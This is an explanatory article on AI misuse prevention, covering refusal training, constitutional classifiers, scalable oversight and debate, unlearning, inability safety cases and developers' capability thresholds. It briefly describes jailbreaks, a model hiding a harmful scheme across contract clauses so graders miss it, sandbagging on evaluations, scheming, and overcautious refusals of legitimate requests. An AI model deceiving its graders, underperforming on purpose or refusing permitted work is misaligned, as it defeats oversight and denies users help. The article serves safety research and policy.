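# Preventing AI misuse by limiting what models can do: capability thresholds, knowledge removal and inability arguments

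## Two ways to prevent misuse: judging requests and removing abilities

AI misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text, and the knowledge that lets them help a microbiology student or a network administrator can also help a poisoner or a hacker. Developers focus on the most serious cases, especially cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons.

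Most defenses against misuse work by per-request judgment. The model itself, a separate program or a human reviewer decides whether each prompt or answer is harmful, and if it is, the user gets no useful reply. A developer can also make sure that the model available to users lacks the dangerous ability, so it does not need to refuse harmful requests. The choice matters little while people understand what their models write, but it becomes very important with superhuman systems (AI systems that outperform the best human experts in the domain under discussion), because a judge who does not understand an answer may not see that it is dangerous.

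### How refusals and classifiers work

Refusal training starts with a model that already has an ability and teaches the model when not to use it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence, describes two kinds of training data. Demonstrations pair a harmful request with a refusal for the model to imitate. Preference comparisons pair one request with two answers, one harmless and one harmful, with the harmless one labelled as better. Developers often train on these labels by reinforcement learning, which gives answers numerical rewards and makes the kinds of answers that earn high rewards more likely. The training data also includes helpful answers to ordinary requests, because a model could otherwise score perfectly by refusing everything.

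These measures don't remove the model's ability. Shah and colleagues cite evidence that training a model to refuse adds only a shallow wrapper around its existing abilities, which helps explain why people keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get around the refusals.

Refusals also depend heavily on how a request sounds. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, gave OpenAI's model o3 two requests for the same technical details about pyrotechnics. The model answered the neutrally worded one in full and refused the one that sounded suspicious. Their replacement method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, grades the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. One reward model (a model whose job is to score answers) compares the answer with a written policy and gives it a safety score *s* between 0 and 1. Another gives a helpfulness score *h* on the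 same scale. The reward is the product:

*r = h × s*

A clear violation has *s* = 0 and gets no reward, however useful it is, while a safe but useless answer gets little. Yuan and colleagues compared a model trained this way with an otherwise matched refusal-trained model on about 9,000 prompts drawn from ChatGPT use. The new model gave safer answers to dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful applications, and did about as well on openly malicious ones.

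*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced a system with two classifiers separate from the model. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the answer as the model produces it. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what is allowed. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example of a rule that allows help with college chemistry homework but forbids help with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. The first version of the system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it required 23.7% more computation and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

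Its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), uses much less compute. It screens all traffic with a light check on the model's internal activity, then sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier that reads prompt and answer together. The refusal rate on production traffic fell to 0.05%. Testers spent over 1,700 hours attacking the system and found no single method that drew highly detailed answers to all the target questions.

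Companies now use these defenses together. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, classifiers and later detection of abuse as successive layers. In a set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as high risk (*Safety overview*, OpenAI, 2026).

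Per-request judgment works tolerably well today and is improving, but every part of it needs labels. The training set that Cunningham and colleagues describe consists of pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is an exchange between a user and the model and *y* is 1 if the exchange contains harmful content and 0 if it does not. Someone or something has to supply *y*. With artificial examples, people decide what counts as harmful earlier, when they write the rules, and a kind of harm that nobody thought to write down produces no examples. Yuan and colleagues use a reward model to recognize harm during training and an automatic grader during testing, and their rubric counts an answer as safe when the grader detects no violation.

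### When the grader cannot see the harm

That rubric is reasonable as long as the grader can follow what the model writes. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI system that drafts legal contracts several thousand pages long, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check. Suppose a client wants to cheat a business partner and asks, in neutral terms, for a contract that protects the client's interests. The system writes one clause on page 212 and another on page 1,840 that are unobjectionable separately but together let the client take the money. A lawyer who reads both and misses the connection will mark the contract as fair.

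The grader saw no violation, so the crooked contract gets *s* = 1 in the reward formula, and perhaps *h* = 0.9 because it serves the client so well. A plainer contract without the trick also gets *s* = 1, but perhaps only *h* = 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model toward the trick. The scores are invented, but the direction of the push follows from the formula. A classifier trained on the same lawyer's labels would learn to let such contracts through.

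The signal can also be missing. Yuan and colleagues' method starts with prompts that already belong to a safety category, so if nobody suspects that contract requests can be dangerous, none of them enters the safety training. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) makes the general point that oversight of AI systems still depends on human judgment, and that the systems learn people's errors of judgment.

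A fair objection is that a grader often doesn't need to understand the answer, because the request itself reveals the harmful purpose. If someone openly asks for a weapon, a grader can tell that the model should refuse without understanding the chemistry. A company can also have its model refuse whole subjects; Yuan and colleagues mention a rule of never answering virology questions as the overcautious extreme. But judging requests fails when people hide their purpose, which is why OpenAI turned to judging outputs, and that gets harder as the systems improve. Refusing a whole subject turns away every honest researcher who works in it.

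The difficulty also varies by field. Testers can run attack software on their own machines to see whether it works, even if they could never have written it. But Shah and colleagues point out that evaluators cannot check whether an amateur could really build a biological weapon with a model's help, and have to use substitutes such as multiple-choice questions about the process. Unrecognized harm is most worrying in fields like this, where nobody can safely try out the model's answer.

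Researchers have worked on the grading problem for a decade under the name "scalable oversight", which covers methods for weaker supervisors, often helped by AI, to judge the work of stronger systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the idea to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, who asked how to make good use of limited human oversight. By 2022, Bowman and colleagues were defining it as the problem of supervising systems that might outperform people at most of the skills involved. Shah and colleagues prefer the term "amplified oversight", and their goal is for human feedback to be as good as it would be if the person understood all the system's reasons for an answer and had unlimited time to reflect.

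The best-known method is debate, in which two copies of an AI system point out flaws in each other's answers and a human judges. In the contract case, a second system would show the lawyer pages 212 and 1,840 side by side and explain the trick, so the lawyer would have to assess a few lines instead of several thousand pages. Debate works only if refuting a lie is easier than getting away with one, which may not be true. Shah and colleagues describe "obfuscated arguments", which split a claim into many smaller claims, one of them false. If neither debater knows which one is false, the honest debater can only guess.

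Experiments have given mixed results. In the studies that Shah and colleagues review, debate did not significantly beat asking a weak AI judge directly when the judge had the same information as the debaters, while training the debaters in another study raised judges' accuracy by about 4%. Earlier work cited in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers some hope, since it found that larger models write answers that are harder to criticize but also become better critics. It is still unclear whether their skill as critics improves fast enough to keep up with the harder answers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that these techniques might not scale to superhuman systems. *Comprehension Audits* finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

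Amplified oversight draws out what the AI system knows about its answer. Shah and colleagues accept that it would not catch a harm the system had failed to foresee, such as a new compound whose destructive properties nobody asked for. Even a perfect debate would therefore not stop a malicious user who spotted a harmful use that the system had missed.

### Leaving the model nothing to refuse

Limiting what a model can do means the defense no longer depends on spotting bad requests, but legitimate users lose the ability too. For example, a model that knows no contract law cannot write a dishonest contract, however the client words the request, and no lawyer has to read thousands of pages to establish that. But the model cannot write an honest contract for a legitimate user either.

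Developers can make the trade in two ways. They can withhold a capable model, by not releasing it or by letting only vetted people use it. The ability still exists, so the developer has to protect the model from theft, but vetted users keep the benefit. OpenAI did a version of this with Astra, when it delayed parts of the release and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. Developers can also release a model that lacks the ability, either because they kept hazardous material out of its training data (data filtering) or because they altered the trained model to remove what it had learned (unlearning). Anyone can then use the model, and the protection depends on whether the ability is really gone and how easily someone could restore it.

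Google DeepMind's paper, published in April 2025, shows where these options fit in a large developer's approach. The approach begins with a threat model, which describes who might cause a harm, what steps they would take, and what help they would need. The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which it must add safeguards or withhold the model. The threshold depends on uplift, which is how much more an actor could do with the model than with the tools they already have. A model that repeats information available in any library may be knowledgeable and still provide very little uplift.

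The developer then tests the model on proxy tasks, which are safe exercises used to estimate the dangerous ability. If the model does badly, the developer can argue that it could not cause the harm even if someone tried to make it do so. This inability argument is the simplest kind of safety case, a term engineers in other industries use for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Under Shah and colleagues' plan, a model shown at this stage to lack the ability needs no special protection against misuse.

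Once a model reaches the threshold, the argument no longer holds and the developer has to rely on mitigations. These include refusal training, monitoring, restrictions on access, security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and "capability suppression", the paper's name for removing or weakening an ability. Inability is therefore the plan's starting point for models that never had the dangerous ability, and something a developer may try to restore in models that have it.

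Shah and colleagues write that completely removing unwanted abilities would be ideal, but that it had so far proved technically elusive and might damage legitimate uses too much to be practical. Ten months later, Bengio and colleagues were somewhat more hopeful about data filtering, which they call effective against some unwanted abilities, but they still describe current unlearning methods as fragile.

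The DeepMind plan is also limited to a certain level of capability. It covers systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. It leaves the novel risks of superintelligence to future work, although DeepMind sees no fundamental obstacle to AI surpassing human ability. At the level the plan covers, the best human experts can still hope to write the tests and understand the results.

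Beyond that level, limiting ability does not obviously remove the need for good judges. A developer who withholds a model must first determine that it is dangerous. One who filters training data must decide which documents to leave out, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* lists such filtering among the methods that rely on human judgment. In *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, the podcast host Daniel Filan raised a related problem with Albanie, a co-author of the DeepMind paper. Refusal training, capability suppression and monitoring all require developers to know beforehand what to refuse, suppress or watch for, so they weaken if an AI system discovers a new danger and people exploit it before the developer understands it. Albanie agreed and said that developers have to keep scanning for new risks.

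Still, these judgments are easier than grading a superhuman answer. Experts can make them before release, once per model or once per document, and people wrote most of the documents, so other people can understand them. Limiting ability may free developers from needing superhuman evaluators, or developers may still need them to choose what to remove and to test that it is gone. Which is true depends on whether a strong model can work out for itself what nobody taught it, and whether testers less capable than the model can tell when it has.

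## How a developer argues that a model is unable to cause a given harm

To make an inability argument, a developer starts with a harm it wants to rule out, identifies threat models for that harm and the abilities they require, and then chooses proxy tasks that test for those abilities. If the model fails the tasks, the developer argues that the harm will not come about through this model.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard form of this argument as one of four ways to argue that an AI system is safe. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause harm (inability), that monitoring and restrictions would prevent it from doing so (control), or that it would not cause harm even if it could (trustworthiness). A credible AI adviser might also one day vouch for the system (deference). Clymer and colleagues expect developers to start with inability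 and move toward deference as systems become more capable. They think an inability argument can provide strong evidence with existing methods, but they rate it weak for very capable systems, because a system that could automate half of the cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the full argument for cyberattacks, using a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model cannot help an amateur break into a water company". Evidence is a test result, an expert's opinion or some other established fact. An argument is the reasoning that connects them, and the template relies mainly on two kinds. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, on the assumption that the parts cover the whole. Substitution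 replaces an untestable claim with a testable one, on the assumption that the two are similar enough. The template also lists "defeaters", which are reasons a step might fail.

The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, notes that people already make an inability argument implicitly whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe. The template suited the models of 2024, but OpenAI could hardly have used it for GPT-6 Astra, given that model's cybersecurity abilities. Developers still need this reasoning for weaker models, for harms that strong models cannot yet cause, and for models that they have tried to make less capable by removing an ability.

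### From the outcome to the threat models

Goemans and colleagues begin with the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They don't put a number on "unacceptable" because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test results to a numerical level of risk.

A safety case is hard to judge if it does not define the harm it rules out. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) reviews Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind's safety case did not define severe harm, so the reviewers had to define it themselves before they could judge the argument. They defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.

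Goemans and colleagues separate attacks that use known techniques from attacks that use new ones. Developers can list the known techniques and test for them. For new ones, the template relies on developers to watch for attacks after release, revise the safety case, and take the model offline in an emergency. This is a plan for responding once the model turns out to be dangerous, so the inability argument itself covers only known techniques. Goemans and colleagues admit that a new attack could do its damage before anyone reacts, and that companies have strong incentives not to switch off a product. Nobody can take a model offline once its weights are public.

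For known attacks, the developer writes threat models. In the template, each combines an attacker, a type of attack and a target. The main example is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend, who looks for weaknesses in critical national infrastructure and exploits them. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers find such scenarios. Developers can start from the most severe outcomes, for instance by studying past attacks such as the Morris Worm and NotPetya, and specify the tools, skills and resources an attack would require.

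No developer can test every combination, so Goemans and colleagues pick the threat models that require the least sophisticated abilities. If a model can't help with the simplest damaging attack, it is unlikely to help with a harder one. The developer has to assume that its list includes the easiest route to harm, but the list may be incomplete because governments keep some attack methods secret. Also, "easiest" usually means easiest for people, so a model may be able to help with an attack that the developer didn't test because human experts find it hard.

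### From the abilities to the proxy tasks

In each threat model, the attacker needs certain abilities to cause the harm. The data analyst has to find a weakness and then exploit it, so a model that is useless at finding weaknesses leaves the analyst with nothing to exploit. A developer can therefore block a whole route to harm by showing that the model lacks one necessary ability, as long as the attacker can't get that ability elsewhere. An analyst who buys details of an unpatched weakness from a criminal needs help only with exploiting it.

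A developer can easily be wrong about which abilities a harm requires. DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both some situational awareness and the stealth skills of the best humans, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. Barrett and colleagues responded with cases of huge damage that involved no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Both were accidents, but they show that one ordinary change can do enormous harm if the person or program making it has access to the right system.

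Once a developer has settled on the abilities, it needs proxy tasks for them. For cyberattacks, these are usually capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. They are easy to grade because the model either finds the string or doesn't. For biological weapons, Clymer and colleagues give the example of a set of questions about weapons development, with accuracy above 50% as the level to watch for.

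The developer then reasons that any model able to do the real task could also do the proxy, so this model, which cannot do the proxy, cannot do the real task. This works only if the proxy demands nothing that the real task doesn't. For example, a model could fail a quiz on obscure facts and still be dangerous, because a weapon-maker could look those facts up. A proxy that is too hard can make a dangerous model look safe, which is a worse mistake than the false alarms an easy proxy may raise about harmless models.

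*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological risks. It used multiple-choice questions to measure what each model knew, sustained manipulation to measure how well it resisted, and open-ended requests to measure how usable its harmful answers were when it gave any. The correlations between these three measures were only 0.33 to 0.56. Twelve models are too few for precise figures, but the results suggest that a knowledge quiz alone is only a rough guide to what a model would write for an attacker.

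The developer also has to decide what score would be worrying. Goemans and colleagues rank attackers in tiers, from novices to well-resourced states, and ask whether the model raises a non-expert to the next tier, a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience. Ideally, testers find the worrying score by having real non-experts and apprentices attempt the tasks using only internet search, but volunteers may not try as hard as criminals would. The tiers also measure only skill, so a model that let the same amateurs launch a hundred times as many attacks might not move any of them up a tier. Goemans and colleagues leave that problem to future research.

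### Trying hard enough to make the model succeed

A model's failure on a test is weak evidence of inability if the testers didn't know how to get its best performance. Goemans and colleagues judge elicitation, the work of getting that performance, against the attacker in the threat model. Limited effort may be enough if the attacker is an amateur, but if it is a state, the testers should give the model tools such as a web browser, build it into scaffolding (software that lets a model plan, run commands and try again), and fine-tune it (train it further on the task). They should keep improving these methods on practice problems until more effort brings little gain.

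Clymer and colleagues regarded fine-tuning on human demonstrations as the best available check. If a model still fails after training on many worked solutions, it probably lacks the ability. But the demonstrations may be too few or too alike, the training may go wrong for technical reasons, or the model may be able to solve the task in a way nobody demonstrated. A state with a private collection of software flaws could also produce better training examples than the developer can. The model might also fail on purpose (sandbagging), which is most worrying when it is more capable than its testers.

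At this step the developer assumes that its testers tried at least as hard as attackers will. A test team may have a dozen people and a few weeks, while a popular model has millions of users who can keep trying as long as it is available. The developer also has to assume that later tools and scaffolds will add little. Past experience casts doubt on this. Clymer and colleagues point to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, as an advance that substantially raised what language models could do. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which reworks DeepMind's scheming case, lists as unresolved the related objection that tools, memory and accumulated context may give the system in use an ability that the tested model lacked.

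### What a run of failures shows

Suppose the testers have done all this well, and the model has made 60 independent attempts without a single success. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^60. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

*(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%*

If the true rate were any higher, the testers would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one success. For *n* attempts with no successes, the bound is about 3/*n* (the rule of three), which gives 5% here. *REIN* (2026), a paper on teaching language models when to abstain from answering, calculates the same kind of bound and reports 4.57% for 64 failures.

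By the same rule, a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts with no successes. Someone who tries 10,000 times at a success rate of 0.1% should expect about ten successes, and the chance of getting none is about 1 in 22,000. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe, but that probability covers the whole period in which the model is in use. To keep the chance of any success in 10,000 attempts down to 0.1%, the success rate per attempt would have to be about one in ten million. Showing that by repetition alone would take about 30 million attempts with no successes.

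How much this matters depends on whether the attacker can tell which attempts succeed. A hacker can run 10,000 attempted exploits and see which one works, but someone with 10,000 sets of instructions for a pathogen, nearly all of them wrong, would have to test them in a laboratory, which is slow, expensive and dangerous.

The bound also applies only to attempts like those in the test. Suppose 2% of the weaknesses in real software are of a kind the model can exploit every time, and it can't exploit any others. A random sample of 60 weaknesses would include none of that kind about 30% of the time, and the testers would then see 60 failures. Their bound of 4.9% would still be correct as an average, but attackers don't choose targets at random. Once somebody notices what the model is good at, they will look for software with that weakness. Testers who ran one task 60 times would learn even less,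 because their bound would apply only to that task.

Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the success rate depends on the elicitation procedure and the scoring rule as well as the model, so changing either can change the rate even if the model stays the same. If a developer runs 3,000 attempts with last year's scaffold and none succeeds, the resulting upper bound on the success rate applies only to that scaffold.

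Kaur's analysis also suggests that skilled elicitation is worth more than a long list of questions. Suppose, for illustration, that a method of testing would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of acceptable ones, and that a fixed list of prompts has to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. A single failure by the method would then provide as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean answers to the list. However, it is hard to establish that the method would work on a dangerous model without a dangerous model to practise on.

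Attacks with several steps complicate the calculation. Testers often divide a long task into milestones and test each one from a prepared starting point, because the model would rarely reach the later ones by itself. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what a model's failure on every such test shows about a campaign of many attempts. Let *p* be the small chance of passing any one of *k* milestones, and *B* the number of attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one. If every failure sends the attacker back to the start, the chance of completing the task is roughly *Bp^k*. If the attacker keeps all progress, it is roughly *(Bp)^k / k!*. With four milestones, doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk in the first case and multiplies it by 16 in the second.

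In their example, a model has failed ten times at each of four milestones. The developer wants to claim, with 97.5% confidence, that an attacker has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. These results support the claim for up to 169 attempts by their simpler calculation if failures erase all progress, but for only 10 if the attacker keeps all progress. A hacker who has gained a foothold in a network can often keep it, so the smaller figure may be more realistic. Both figures assume that the model is no more likely to pass a milestone in a real attack than it was from the testers' prepared positions, and the tests cannot confirm that.

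### Reasoning back to the outcome

The developer can then argue that because the model failed the proxy tasks, it lacks the abilities that the easiest threat models require, and therefore gives attackers no meaningful help with known kinds of attack. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in this argument as either true or false, but suggest that future safety cases could assign probabilities to the claims.

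Suppose a developer is 90% sure of each of five assumptions: that its threat models are complete, that the abilities it tested are necessary, that the proxies are easier than the real tasks, that its testers tried as hard as attackers will, and that later tools will add little. If these are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.9^5, or about 59%. The other 41% is the chance that at least one is false, not the chance of a disaster, since a model can be harmless even when the argument for its harmlessness is flawed. Repeating the same tests would barely raise the 59%, because they provide almost no evidence about any of the five assumptions.

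When Barrett and colleagues reviewed DeepMind's case on scheming, they judged that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in actual use. Inability is harder to show for scheming than for misuse, because the model itself may be trying to deceive the testers, but both arguments have to extend results from test tasks to real use.

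One response is to rely less on inability arguments. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* relies mainly on control measures. It notes that many of the objections it lists would defeat an inability argument on its own, and says there is a strong case for dropping the inability part altogether. However, developers cannot avoid inability arguments entirely, because to argue that safeguards will hold, they have to show that users and the model are unable to get around them. Clymer and colleagues would show this with the same kind of argument.

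### Leaving a margin for error

The usual way to allow for these doubts is to stop relying on the argument well before the model becomes dangerous. To use invented numbers, suppose experts think a model would be dangerous if it could solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and that better scaffolds could add up to 25 percentage points before the next round of testing. The developer should stop relying on the argument when the model reaches 35%. In general, the margin below the dangerous score has to be at least as large as the improvement that could happen before the next test.

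A developer can also use an easier task as an early warning. Goemans and colleagues propose testing whether a model can find software flaws. Their tasks range from locating a known flaw using a short description, to finding flaws that existing tools can detect, to finding complex new flaws that those tools would miss. A developer worried mainly about the complex new flaws can stop claiming inability as soon as the model can find flaws that existing tools detect. Companies include such warning levels in their safety frameworks. The AI Security Institute adds that confidence in an inability argument should fall gradually as scores approach the threshold, since a model that scores just below it is not much safer than one that scores just above it.

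Better elicitation shrinks the margin, so developers have to retest models they have already released. Goemans and colleagues suggest following public leaderboards for AI agents to see which new techniques work. If a model's score crosses the warning level on a retest, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model, but only if it still controls the weights. Once it has published the weights, the margin has to cover every improvement anyone makes for as long as copies exist, including further training on dangerous material.

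A wide margin protects against underestimating how well a model can do the tested tasks, but not against overlooking a threat model or choosing proxies that have little to do with the real attack.

### What safety engineers object to

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries were writing safety cases for decades before AI researchers took up the idea. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticizes the AI versions by the standards of that tradition, mainly for starting too late. In those industries, engineers start a safety case when they start designing the system and maintain it until the system is retired. AI researchers mostly start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because their tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues reply that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their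 development, not because they didn't crash in tests.

They also find faults in particular AI safety cases. In the cyber template, the claim about novel attacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. Clymer and colleagues had recommended that outside experts write a "risk case" against each system, for regulators to read beside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have considered risk cases and rejected them. Appointing a critic may still be sound, since Barrett and colleagues wrote three counter-cases against DeepMind's argument and found them a good way to expose its weak points.

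Feakins and colleagues want developers to begin by listing hazards and deciding how much risk is tolerable. Developers should then eliminate the hazards they can and make the others less likely or less severe. They should record each hazard and what they did about it in a hazard log, and someone responsible for the system should decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The paper illustrates this with a diagram that starts from the goal that the system does not lead to a catastrophe. The diagram covers two hazards, including the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and lists controls for each during development, at deployment and afterwards.

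The criticism about timing is fair, although the AI researchers had made modest claims. Goemans and colleagues call their template a proof of concept, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents its inability argument only as an illustration, without claiming that it would be sufficient. The researchers rely so heavily on tests because AI developers discover what a model can do only after training it, whereas aircraft engineers build to a detailed specification, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. Many organizations also build on another company's model, which can change without notice. Feakins and colleagues expect many of their own field's quantitative methods to work poorly for AI.

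Their brief example of how to reduce weapons risk shows how hard it is to make a model incapable of harm. They say the dangerous ability comes from hazardous material in the training data, which developers cannot remove completely because there is so much data. They therefore turn to safety training and guardrails, which rely on judging requests. An inability argument is supposed to avoid that reliance.

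Evidence from development could make an inability argument much stronger. If a model trained on unfiltered internet text fails a test sixty times, the reason might only be that the testers prompted it badly. The same sixty failures are more convincing if the developer can also document that it kept the relevant material out of the training data, because that is a separate reason to expect the model to fail.

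## Capability thresholds: how they are set and what happened as models reached them

A developer that relies on an inability argument has to decide what it will do when the argument fails, preferably before it has a profitable model ready for release. Developers usually do this by setting capability thresholds. Each threshold is an if-then rule with three parts: a description of a dangerous ability, a test that indicates when a model may have it, and a response the developer must then make.

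CB-1 is Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons of known kinds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes it as the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results. In one test, the model plans the whole process of acquiring a pathogen, and Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable. Anthropic's response includes classifiers that block dangerous exchanges as they happen, payments to people who report jailbreaks, and protection of the weights against theft.

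Any of the three parts can fail. If the description is vague, people can argue indefinitely about whether a model fits it. If every new model passes the test, the test no longer distinguishes between them. The company may also fail to carry out the response. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biology filters were missing from contractors' conversations for eleven months, a lapse the company disclosed in August 2026.

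### How the companies' thresholds compare

Anthropic sets its chemical and biological thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its cyber tiers come from a separate compliance framework that it uses to meet Californian and European rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold each for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, quotes the High thresholds. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and the table paraphrases those in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

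| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological and chemical weapons | CB-1: significantly helps people with a basic technical background make or obtain a weapon and use it | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Uplift level 1: helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
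| New biological and chemical weapons | CB-2: replaces the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work without human help | No separate level |
| Cyberattacks, lower threshold | Tier 1: gives meaningful help with known methods, but needs people to complete large operations | High: removes obstacles to larger operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Uplift level 1: helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
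| Cyberattacks, higher threshold | Tier 2: runs whole operations by itself, develops new offensive methods and adapts to persist | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems by itself, or devises and carries out new attack strategies from a general goal | No separate level |

OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 matters because the baseline is fixed. If a developer compares each model only with the one before it, ten small improvements in a row can each look harmless even though together they make the model dangerous. ChatGPT came out after 2021, so a comparison with that year's tools counts nearly all the help that chatbots have added.

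Google DeepMind defines its levels by expected harm, which is what people ultimately care about, but no test measures it directly. To apply the levels, the company has to combine what the model can do with estimates of how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed. Anthropic and OpenAI define their thresholds by a model's abilities, which are easier to test, but words like "significantly" and "meaningful" in the definitions still leave a lot to judgment.

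### From finding an ability to failing to exclude it

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model could keep the company's standard protections only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise it needed stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The burden of proof was therefore on anyone claiming that a model was not capable enough to need them.

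Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model for which Anthropic could not meet that burden. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) covers trials of whether the model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons, probing by experts, several sets of virology questions, and a test of whether the model could design DNA that would evade screening by companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic could not rule out the dangerous ability, though it did not conclude that Opus 4 had it, and it released the model with ASL-3 protections.

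OpenAI made a similar decision that July about ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off its early warning for cyberattacks. The company judged that the model was still below the critical level, but it thought a later version might reach it within months and sped up its work on safeguards.

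Failing to rule out an ability is very different from finding that a model has it. Testers need a demonstration or something close to it to show that the ability exists, such as amateurs with the model completing a task that amateurs without it cannot. Ruling the ability out requires a full inability argument, including threat models, proxy tasks and elicitation. In a wide range of cases the evidence supports neither conclusion, and the developer's policy has to cover what happens in them.

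A simple calculation shows why a developer would add safeguards in those cases. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the ability, *L* the expected loss from releasing it unprotected if it does, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards would prevent the loss, they are worth adding when

*pL > C, or equivalently p > C/L*

If the loss *L* would be 50 times the cost *C*, the developer should act once *p* exceeds 2%. A developer that waited until it was 95% sure would leave the model unprotected at every probability between 2% and 95%. Real safeguards prevent only part of the loss, which raises the 2% figure somewhat, but for a biological attack *L* may be far more than 50 times *C*, which would lower it.

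The formula may also explain why companies accepted this rule for their lower thresholds. Those thresholds mostly required them to add classifiers and security, and they could still sell the model. When the required response is to withhold the model, *C* is much larger, so a company has both a better reason and a stronger temptation to ask for more proof.

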